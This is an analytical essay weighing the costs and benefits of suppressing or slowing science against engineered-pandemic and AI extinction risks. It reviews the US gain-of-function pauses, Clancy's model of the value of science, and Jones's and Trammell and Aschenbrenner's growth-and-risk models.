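The broad ban stops most work on pathogens, including vaccine research, so it delays the defence by eight years. If some dangerous work continues in secret, the ban delays the threat by only two years and raises the total risk from 7.3% to 12.0%. It would have to delay the threat by about seven years to keep the risk from rising. The narrow rule covers only the most dangerous experiments. It delays the threat by four years and the defence by one, and lowers the risk to 4.3%.

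In this example, strict enforcement makes the broad ban work. A system using advanced AI might enforce it that strictly, but people would still wait eight years longer for protection against natural pandemics. Under the narrow rule, the risk is slightly lower and the wait is one year.

A delay that affects dangerous and protective technology equally lowers the total risk by just half a percentage point, and only because fewer of the dangerous years fall before 2060.

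### Von Neumann's argument and the replies

A narrow rule is possible only if regulators can tell harmful research from useful research. In his 1955 article, von Neumann thought they could not do this in the long run because the sciences depend on one another too closely. His evidence was military secrecy, which he thought kept knowledge separate for perhaps five years. He expected an attempt to divide a whole field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years. He also thought that prohibiting technology would go against the spirit of industrial society.

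The history of mRNA vaccines supports the first part of the argument, since they drew on work in several fields with no obvious connection to a pandemic. But a policy can still be useful within von Neumann's time limits. In the example, the narrow rule works even though it delays the threat by only four years. If a defence is on its way, a separation that lasts five or ten years may be long enough.

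Nick Bostrom, who proposed differential technology development, wants to change the order in which inventions arrive. In a 2019 paper that Wen (2024) quotes in *Differential technology development*, he argues that it matters whether a technology is developed, and also when, by whom and in what context.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, argue that the policy can work only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. Their main example is clean energy, where governments have sped up a substitute for a harmful technology. Sandberg, in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped.

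Sandberg gives a practical reason to speed up defences instead of relying on bans. A ban can fail if one laboratory ignores it, while a defence can succeed if one funder pays for it. He also finds that bans work best on technologies that need large, visible facilities and that few people want, and work badly on cheap technologies that are easy to hide. Because researchers and companies usually obey the law and criminals do not, a ban on a cheap technology is likely to delay defenders for longer than attackers, as the leaky ban does in the example.

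Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as air filtration, vaccines and secure software. He prefers this to global controls on technology, partly because such controls would concentrate power. *Beyond Defensive Technology* goes further by considering technologies that would work only when used for defence.

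Foresight is the less reliable of the two conditions. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on radar reflections because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with nuclear weapons or experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily. Even in those cases, some defences depend on the dangerous work.

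### The American pauses on pathogen research

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories and a long dispute over bird flu experiments, the US government paused new funding for research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious among mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

Some virologists replied that the pause had included protective research. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, was adapting the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice do not become ill with MERS, so scientists had no convenient animal for testing vaccines and drugs. Other virologists warned that the pause's wording could cover routine work on flu vaccines and drug resistance.

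The rules allowed exemptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security. In December 2014, about two months after the pause began, the NIH let some of the MERS work resume. It eventually exempted ten of the 21 affected projects, five on flu and five on MERS. The delay probably did little harm to projects that were exempted quickly, but the loss could have been much larger for projects that waited the full three years or proposals that scientists never submitted.

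In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. From the start, the new rules exempted disease surveillance and the development and production of vaccines. This is closer to the narrow rule in the example, because researchers doing clearly protective work do not have to stop and wait for permission. However, a dangerous experiment may also qualify as vaccine research and avoid review.

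In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a disease-causing agent more dangerous in certain ways. The order covered many more agents than the 2014 pause and ended American funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report them to the White House science office for review. By July the NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, where research on drug resistance helps improve treatments. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the deadline passed without one, so researchers had to plan new projects without knowing what the permanent rules would allow.

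There seems to be no estimate of how long either pause delayed dangerous methods, or of how long it delayed defences. Without both numbers, nobody can say whether the pauses lowered the total risk. Laboratories abroad and those with private money could continue the research, which limited both the benefit and the harm of the pauses.

### Cancelled mRNA projects

In August 2025 the US health department announced it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It had already cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to other kinds of vaccine. The department let a few late-stage projects finish and did not cancel other uses of mRNA.

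The cancellations were a funding decision rather than part of a suppression regime, but they could also delay a defence. Suppose that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has a 2% chance of starting in any year, and that the cancellations would delay a vaccine against it by a month. The expected loss is about 22,000 lives a year using Barnsley and colleagues' estimate, or 1,800 using Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate. At the value per death used earlier, even the lower figure is worth about $3 billion a year.

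The true delay could be much shorter than a month, because companies and other governments still fund mRNA vaccines. The replacement projects could also produce something useful. But under these assumptions, an expected delay of five days would cost about $500 million in one year, as much as the cancelled projects were worth.

### Whether progress favours defence

If general progress helped defenders much more than attackers, slowing all of science would usually be a mistake, but the evidence that it does is thin. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first, and defenders gain later as they close the remaining gaps. Their argument is theoretical and does not show how far along in this process any particular field is.

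In biology, attackers have some lasting advantages because they do not need to run safety trials or treat billions of people. Scientists designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within days or weeks, but testing, manufacturing and delivery took far longer. By December 2021, only about 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated. Clancy cites research finding that the difficulty of laboratory work has held back biological weapons more than any shortage of materials has. AI that makes such work easier could therefore help attackers before it helps defenders.

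Defenders gain more than attackers from other kinds of progress. Barnsley and colleagues found that better manufacturing and health systems would have raised the number of lives saved by having vaccines earlier from 8.33 million to 11.0 million. Such improvements offer little to someone trying to spread a disease. Medicine's long success against infections is also some evidence that progress favours defenders, though almost all of that success was against natural diseases, not ones designed to defeat a vaccine.

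The balance between preventing harm and delaying protective technology probably differs from one kind of research to another, which weakens the case for slowing or speeding up all of science. Forecasters disagree widely about the danger from engineered pandemics. Some economic models suggest that faster growth could shorten the dangerous period by making societies rich enough to pay for safety.

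## A model of science that also brings engineered pandemics

Clancy weighs the benefits of science against the danger of engineered pandemics. In the May 2024 version of the model, science does more good than harm unless the new dangers add more than about 0.13% to 0.15% to each person's yearly risk of death. Forecasters expect a much smaller increase. But a small risk of human extinction can reverse the result, because losing the whole future may outweigh slightly higher incomes and longer lives. The result also depends on how soon AI or something else transforms the world, since most of the benefits take more than seventy years to arrive.

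### The break-even for two generations

Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause lowers incomes and worsens health in later decades. It also delays by a year the start of a "time of perils", when terrorists or other small groups become able to make viruses deadlier than any natural one. That delay could prevent some attacks altogether if defences, perhaps developed with AI, arrive first.

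A simple version of the model has a parent who cares equally about a child and a future grandchild, each with a lifetime welfare of U. The time of perils begins when the child is born, and from then on everyone has an extra probability d of dying each year. One more year of peril costs 2dU, because if the child dies the grandchild is never born. The benefits of science come late, so only the grandchild receives them. If science raises lifetime welfare by a proportion x through income and y through longer life, the costs equal the benefits when

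2dU = (x + y)U, so d = (x + y) / 2

On Clancy's logarithmic scale, where a healthy year is worth 2 units, the 0.25% gain in later incomes adds 0.0025 units, so x is 0.125%. Global life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years, which makes y about 0.261%. The break-even risk is therefore 0.193%, or roughly 0.2% a year. Clancy thinks the inputs are uncertain enough that it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%.

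Caring about more generations raises the break-even risk, as long as the benefits last. If we include a great-grandchild, three lives are at risk and two benefit, so the break-even risk is 0.26%. It approaches 0.39% as the number of generations grows.

### What forecasters expected

Clancy estimated the actual risk using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. About 170 people took part. Half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and half were experts in subjects such as biosecurity. They debated online and revised their answers. The table shows the median final probability that a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

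| Type of pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Clancy converted these totals into yearly risks of an engineered pandemic. The superforecasters' answers fit a risk of 0.04% that doubles to 0.08% around 2038. The experts' answers fit a rise from 0.18% to 0.58% around 2037. He then assumed that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of people kills 2% on average, and that a worse one kills 20% unless it kills everyone.

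The time of perils then adds 0.0021% to each person's yearly risk of death on the superforecasters' figures, and 0.0385% on the experts'. Clancy compares the first risk to an extra pandemic with COVID-19's 2021 death toll every 48 years, and the second to one every two and a half years. Both risks are far below the break-even. Nearly 60% of the experts' figure comes from the small chance that a pathogen kills everyone.

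The forecasts are only weak evidence that a time of perils is coming. The changes in yearly risk are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, and only 14 biosecurity experts answered. The tournament also ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasters had seen little of how AI could help amateurs with laboratory work.

### The inputs of the full model

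| Input | Value | How Clancy obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before science benefits the average person | 74 years | 20 years from discovery to technology, then 54 years to spread worldwide |
| Growth lost through a one-year pause | 0.25 percentage points | A quarter of the 1% yearly growth that comes from science and technology |
| Share of health gains due to science | 56% | Half directly, plus an eighth of the half due to economic growth |
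| Yearly chance that past trends stop applying | 2% | 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.3% for another economic break, 0.08% for extinction from other causes |
| Start of the time of perils | 15 years away | The tournament forecasts |

The model's 54 years for benefits to spread worldwide is a compromise between 48 years for health and 60 for income. World life expectancy in 2019, for example, was about the same as American life expectancy in 1976. A new virus could cross the world in weeks, so people in the model face the dangers of science decades before they receive most of its benefits.

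The growth effect rests partly on guesses. Clancy assumes that 30% of technological progress relies directly on science and would slow by half during a pause, and that another 50% relies on it indirectly and would slow by a fifth. Together these give the 25% reduction. The assumption that science directly produces half of all health gains is also rough.

The 2% chance works like a discount rate. It covers any change so large that nobody can use past trends to predict what a pause would do, and Clancy counts no effects of the pause after that. The chance that past trends still apply when the benefits arrive 74 years later is about 22%.

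### The value of a year of science

Clancy measures results against the good done by giving $1 to a person who earns $50,000 a year, which is worth 1/50,000 of a unit on the logarithmic scale. He divides the total welfare gain from a year of science by the about $357 billion the world spends on basic science each year, then compares the gain per dollar with the gift. A result of 331 means that the average dollar spent on science does 331 times as much good as the gift. At that rate, a year of science is equivalent to about 1.2 billion years of healthy life.

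| Risk estimate | Added yearly risk of death | Baseline model | Model with more realistic health |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0% | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even, baseline model | 0.155% | 0 | below 0 |
| Break-even, realistic health | 0.132% | above 0 | 0 |

The baseline result is so high because of the assumption that a one-year pause permanently lowers population growth from 0.6% to 0.5967% a year, which over centuries means that far fewer people are born. In the more realistic version, 130 million people are born every year with or without the pause, and further gains in life expectancy become harder to achieve. The direct value of better health falls from 175 to 25, and the value of higher income from 68 to 39.

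Clancy prefers the realistic version and puts the return at roughly 70 in his summary, or around 60 in his closing discussion. That version fits population forecasts better, and its health and income gains are similar in size, as Nordhaus also found. In *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, Clancy's preferred figure for an earlier version of the model was 220, so the size of the return is not well established. The realistic version also reduces the benefit of delaying the perils, since people born after the perils begin gain nothing from the delay, so the break-even risk is more stable.

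In April 2026, Clancy estimated in *What's New Under the Sun* that a one-off rise in American growth from 2% to 2.1%, with a matching improvement in health, would be worth $1.2 trillion. That calculation leaves out catastrophic risk. In the realistic version of the 2024 model, the risk that the experts forecast would cancel about 30% of the return.

### Adding the risk of extinction

So far the model counts the people a pandemic kills but not the loss of humanity's future. The superforecasters' forecasts in the tournament imply a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 625,000 during the time of perils, and the experts' forecasts imply 1 in 4,375, about 140 times as high.

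In the realistic version, with the experts' risk of death, a year of science produces benefits equal to about eight days of the whole world's present welfare. It also brings one more year of peril, with a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing everything that would come later. The expected loss therefore exceeds the benefits if the future is worth more than 4,375 times eight days, or about 95 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, the benefits equal about 11 days, and the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare for the expected loss to exceed them.

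| Forecasts | Break-even value of the future, baseline model | Break-even value, realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 91,000 years of present welfare | 19,000 years |
| Experts | 470 years | 95 years |

Many people would value the future at more than 95 years of present welfare, because it would be worth that much if humanity survived another century and lived about as well as it does now. If people became ten times richer, each year would be worth slightly more than two of today's years. With a steady population and 1% growth, the future is worth more than 95 years at any discount rate below about 1.4%, but more than 19,000 years only at rates below about 0.05%.

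The choice of forecast therefore matters far more for extinction than for ordinary deaths. Clancy also assumes that nobody could engineer an extinction-level pathogen before the time of perils begins. This assumption places all the risk in that period, which makes delaying the period look more valuable.

### When a pause cannot delay the danger

When exactly the time of perils starts has little effect on the results. Clancy tested an extreme case in which it begins next year unless science stops now, and another in which a pause comes too late to delay it. The table uses the baseline model and leaves out the value of the future beyond current trends.

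| Forecasts | Perils begin in 15 years | Perils begin next year | A pause cannot delay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 326 | 325 | 330 |
| Experts | 239 | 227 | 305 |

If the perils could begin next year, the break-even risk falls from 0.155% to 0.132%. If a pause cannot delay them, science is worth having at any level of risk, because stopping it lowers income and health without making anyone safer. The extinction argument against faster science then fails too. A pause could be unable to delay the perils if scientists have already published what an attacker needs to know, and AI developed outside universities will eventually help people use it.

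Faster science could also reduce the danger from engineered pandemics. Soon after the COVID-19 pandemic began, about 5% of new scientific papers were about the disease. American funding for infectious disease research had earlier risen sharply in response to AIDS and later the threat of bioterrorism. The tournament's experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, although they did not say how much of the fall would come from science.

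But safety research would have to be very effective to make up for an earlier start to the time of perils. With a 2% chance each year that the current period ends, the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average. If an extra year of science adds a year of danger, it must also cut the risk in every year by about a fiftieth, or 2%, for the total risk of extinction to fall. Clancy estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary death rates by only about 0.26%. Science would have to reduce the risk from engineered pandemics by about eight times that percentage, or end the time of perils sooner.

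### Superforecasters or experts?

Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being closer to the truth than the experts. He notes that participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the risk at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. However, predicting other people's answers is a different skill from estimating the risk correctly.

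He also suspects that pessimistic people are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The third of participants who were most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, volcano or other natural disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the third who were least worried gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with natural disasters, so general pessimism probably explains part of the difference.

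Clancy's evidence from past forecasts is thin. In a study published in 2014, futurists and biosecurity experts gave probabilities that add up to 2.75 expected biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Apparently only one occurred. Even if 2.75 was the correct expected number, the chance of at most one attack would be about one in four.

If the experts are right, Clancy estimates a 50% chance that slower science could still delay the danger and a 50% chance that faster science would not reduce it. Multiplying these by the 25% chance that the experts are right gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concludes that people should speed up science and reduce technological risks as separate goals, with exceptions for unusually dangerous research.

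A 6% chance can still determine the answer if the possible loss is large enough. Multiplying it by the experts' extinction risk gives about a 1 in 70,000 chance of extinction for each extra year of peril. If the benefits of science equal 11 days of world welfare, this risk cancels them out when the future is worth about 2,000 years of present welfare. This rough figure ignores the superforecasters' small extinction risk and any cases where science makes extinction less likely. Clancy declines to combine his probabilities this way because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

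### Discounting and the omission of AI

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released reviews of the model by Mike Hinge (2024) and Gregory Lewis (2024), among others. Clancy replied in *Authors’ response to Unjournal evaluations* (2024).

Commenters on *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* disagree about discounting. One critic objects that even a constant rate of 1% gives almost no weight to people 10,000 years from now. By that reasoning, the critic argues, prehistoric people could have accepted the loss of all later civilisation for a slightly better meal. Another commenter defends discounting as a way to account for uncertainty, which grows over time. The critic would accept a rate that starts at 1% and falls over the centuries.

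The objection casts doubt on Clancy's view that an extinction threshold of 19,000 or 91,000 years is very high, but not on the thresholds themselves, because he calculates them without assuming a value for the future. If humanity spread into space and its population grew a thousandfold, 19 years of that future would be worth 19,000 years of present welfare. As another commenter points out, this assumes that a thousand times as many people matter a thousand times as much, which many philosophers reject.

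Another reader asked why Clancy left out dangers from AI, which the tournament's participants rated higher than those from engineered pathogens. Clancy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that academic science is not the main driver of AI progress. This is a good reason for a funder of academic research to leave out AI, but not for a government considering a suppression regime that would also cover companies.

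AI affects the model through the 2% yearly chance that past trends stop applying. AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that, which implies a 27.5% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Clancy based this figure on a panel whose members gave chances from about 10% to 45%. The top of that range implies nearly 3% a year from AI alone. The table uses higher rates in his baseline formula and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

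| Yearly chance that past trends stop applying | Return with no time of perils | Break-even yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 331 | 0.155% |
| 3% | 54 | 0.064% |
| 5% | 4 | 0.014% |

At 5%, the break-even risk is below the experts' estimate of 0.0385%, so on their figures science would do net harm even without counting the lost future. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0021%, science would still do net good. The break-even risk falls because the chance that past trends last 74 years drops from 22% to about 2%, while the perils are still only 15 years away. But an AI transformation could spread the benefits of science much faster than in the past, or make earlier discoveries more useful. The formula leaves out both possibilities, so it may understate how much value a pause would lose.

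## How much growth to give up for safety

Clancy's model assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, and this assumption matters a lot when the danger is extinction. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, a society with logarithmic welfare would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than in the logarithmic case, the society would accept only a 2% to 4% chance, or more than a quarter if the technology also halves death rates. Jones assumes that stopping is safe, but other models suggest that slower growth can raise the total risk, because a richer society spends more on safety and gets through dangerous periods sooner.

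### Why richer people pay more for survival

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, compare buying more things with living longer. A third car adds little to a person's life, but an extra year lets her enjoy everything she already has for another year. They write the welfare, or utility, of a year of life as

u(c) = b + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where c is consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant b sets how good it is to be alive, compared with a value of zero for being dead. If γ is above 1, a year's utility can never exceed b, however rich a person becomes. If γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes b + log c, which has no upper limit.

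The value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is then

v(c) = b × c^(γ − 1) − 1 / (γ − 1)

or b + log c when γ is 1. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, so v is about 6.

Suppose γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1. Then b must be 7, and a year's utility is 7 − 1/c. Doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, while a second year of life at today's consumption adds 6. A person would give up about 6% of the year's consumption to remove a 1% risk of losing the year. Someone twice as rich would give up about 12%. With logarithmic utility, the share would rise only from 5.8% to 6.5%.

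Hall and Jones use this reasoning to explain why health care grew from 5.2% of American spending in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. They calculate that the best share will probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century. Insurance and expensive new treatments could also explain the past rise, although health spending has grown faster than income in almost every rich country, whatever its health system.

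### Stopping research or redirecting it

Charles Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, applies the same idea to research. In a simple version that he compares to Russian roulette, each round of research either raises consumption by a proportion g or, with probability π, kills everyone. Research is worth the risk if

g > [π / (1 − π)] × v(c)

Suppose a round of research raises consumption by 2% and has a 0.1% chance of disaster. At today's v of 6, the risk is equivalent to losing 0.6% of consumption, so research should continue. If γ is 2, research should stop once people are about three times as rich as today. With logarithmic utility, it should continue until they are about a million times as rich.

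Research can also save lives, so Jones builds a second version in which scientists can work on either raising consumption or reducing deaths. If γ is high enough, scientists gradually move to life-saving work. In his numerical example, consumption could grow by 3.2% a year in the long run, but the best rate is 1.3%. GDP still grows by 3.2% because it includes the life-saving goods. This version therefore supports redirecting research but gives no reason to slow it overall.

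The shift happens if γ exceeds 1 + β, where β is the percentage fall in death rates from spending 1% more on health. Jones cites estimates of β between 0.1 and 0.3, so γ has to be above about 1.1 to 1.3. The evidence on γ is mixed. Two studies that tracked the value of life over time found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of about 2. A comparison across many studies found that it rose more slowly than income. Health's share of American research spending grew from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, as the model predicts, but research may simply have followed the growth of the health industry.

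### The A.I. Dilemma

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI technology that raises growth to 10% a year but could cause human extinction. If g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk, then after T years consumption has multiplied by e^(gT) and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT). One more year brings a gain worth g and a loss worth δ × v(c), both as shares of consumption. Society should therefore stop when

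v(c) = g / δ

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10. Society should run the technology until v rises from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. If γ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
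| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is 5, which is below today's v. In that case, society should not use the technology at all, whichever γ is right. Jones made up both risk figures, so the results show only how strongly the answer depends on γ and δ. The discount rate and population size have no effect because they change the gains and losses in the same proportion.

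In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
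| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises a year's utility only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a risk of one in seven if living standards otherwise did not rise. Ordinary growth would eventually produce much of the same gain, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

Longer lives do not lose value in this way. In the model, the planner discounts future benefits by 1% a year because they come later and by another 1% to account for deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of a constant yearly benefit from 50 to 67 times its yearly amount. This increase alone justifies taking a 25% risk.

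But this calculation assumes that death rates would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve them anyway after fifty years, the acceptable risk from this source falls to about 16%, or to about 8% if it would do so after twenty. A restriction that delays longer lives is therefore much easier to justify than one that prevents them.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make a planner less cautious. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they halve. The 91% figure depends on a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once death rates fall. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, Jones calculates that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%. According to his publication list,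 *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he rebuilt this second model around lifetime utility in 2024, so the 2023 figures are best read as illustrations.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

Stopping technological progress is not safe if existing technology is dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Faster growth means fewer years at each level, so it lowers the total risk as long as technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any rate of growth.

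Suppose that at the normal pace the yearly risk is 0.1% for 40 years, then 0.5% for 40 years, then zero.

| Policy | Total risk after 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 8.6% | 21% | 21% |
| Twice the pace | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Technology stays as it is today | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% |

Doubling the pace brings the more dangerous stage forward by 20 years but halves its length. Stagnation is the safest policy for the first 120 years but the most dangerous in the long run, so the choice depends partly on how far ahead a government looks. It also depends on how high risk peaks. A commenter in the forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argues that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and the peak is very high.

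In this example, a ten-year pause at the start adds ten years of 0.1% annual risk, which raises the total risk from 21.3% at the normal pace to 22.1%. The pause would still reduce the total risk if safety work during those years cut the risk in the dangerous stage by more than 5%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let a planner give up consumption for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, then

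consumption = A × x

yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are constants and β is larger than α. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology quadruples and people take the whole gain as consumption, the yearly risk also quadruples. If they let consumption rise by only half, the risk falls by 44%.

A poor society takes the whole gain because it badly needs the consumption, but as it gets richer it gives up more and more of the gain for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as pollution often does when countries develop. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. This result also depends on γ. Once people are rich, the planner lets the yearly risk fall roughly in proportion to c^(1 − γ), so if γ is 2, doubling consumption halves the risk. With logarithmic utility, the risk falls too slowly and catastrophe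 eventually becomes certain.

In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. A government that holds growth below that rate loses income and also increases total risk.

### Conditions under which the argument fails

Faster growth can raise the total risk if it speeds up dangerous technology but not protection. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and speeding up the dangerous technology then makes a catastrophe certain when humanity might otherwise have avoided it.

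The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from living with it. Suppose ten experiments remain and each has a 1% chance of causing extinction. The total risk is 9.6% whether scientists finish in ten years or a hundred, and stopping after five experiments lowers it to 4.9%. If haste doubles the risk of each experiment, the total for all ten rises to 18%. Many worries about advanced AI are of this kind, since developers may have only one chance to get a powerful system right.

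Governments may also fail to spend more on safety as they grow richer. A commenter in another forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and that wealth does not remove this fear. Even if governments do spend more, it may not be enough. Aschenbrenner found in the original 2020 version of the model that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

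### How much to spend on AI risk

Governments can also pay for safety without slowing growth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of per capita GDP. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

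The 5% figure is the value of removing the whole risk. A programme that removed a fifth of it would be worth about 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion in the United States. In most of the cases that Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The weak point is that nobody knows how much risk an extra billion dollars of safety research would remove.

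Other economists reach similar conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people should devote substantial resources to reducing the risk, and in some cases should prefer not to develop transformative AI. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

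*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines the timing of safety spending by modeling an AI company that divides its computing power between faster development, safety research and serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates in this model, so research done early reduces the danger in every later year.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how long a milestone is delayed when research gets a smaller share of resources. Suppose developers would otherwise reach the milestone in five years, their total resources grow by 60% a year, and doubling the resources for research speeds it up by 41%. Halving research's share then delays the milestone by only about 13 months. If total resources were constant, the delay would be about two years. Capping the share that goes to research therefore causes little delay when total resources are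 growing quickly.

### Unequal gains, safety spending and narrower rules

*The A.I. Dilemma* uses the preferences of an average American, but Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk for higher living standards. If γ is 2, a person with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5. At a yearly risk of 2%, she would want to run the technology until her consumption had risen by 71%, while the average American would not run it at all. Worldwide suppression based on American preferences would therefore be too cautious for much of the world. Unequal gains can make people more cautious. If most of the profits go to the owners of AI companies and the average person's consumption grows by only 5% a year, that person should refuse even a 1% yearly risk.

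The main model also leaves out the possibility of making the technology safer. Suppose spending 1% of GDP a year on safety halved the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. With a γ of 2, the technology would go from never worth using to worth using for about four and a half years, and its extra growth would cover the cost of the safety work within weeks. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option to pause for safety research. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases. Nick Bostrom's model of when to deploy advanced AI also weighs the safety gained by waiting against what is lost by waiting.

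Jones also assumes that a single technology brings all the extra growth and all the danger. If a narrower rule removed 80% of a 2% yearly risk and only 20% of the growth, g / δ would rise from 5 to 20. With a γ of 2, society could then run the permitted technology until consumption had tripled, at a total risk of about 5%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow bans on risky production methods, but in their main model technology keeps advancing at the same rate whatever people ban. They therefore leave out the loss of future discoveries, which could be the largest downside of restricting research itself.

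## Present lives against future generations

How long a delay is worth accepting depends on whose lives count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible for everyone who will ever live, should accept a delay of millions of years to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Discounting future welfare, or expecting high risk to last for many centuries, greatly shortens that delay. Bostrom also finds that someone who counts only people alive today might wait just eight months before using a technology that could end aging but has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Giving weight to humanity's survival lengthens that wait to years or decades.

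### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asks what humanity loses while the energy of other stars goes unused. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once. If each person lives about a century, every century of delay prevents 10^23 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay prevents more than ten trillion lives.

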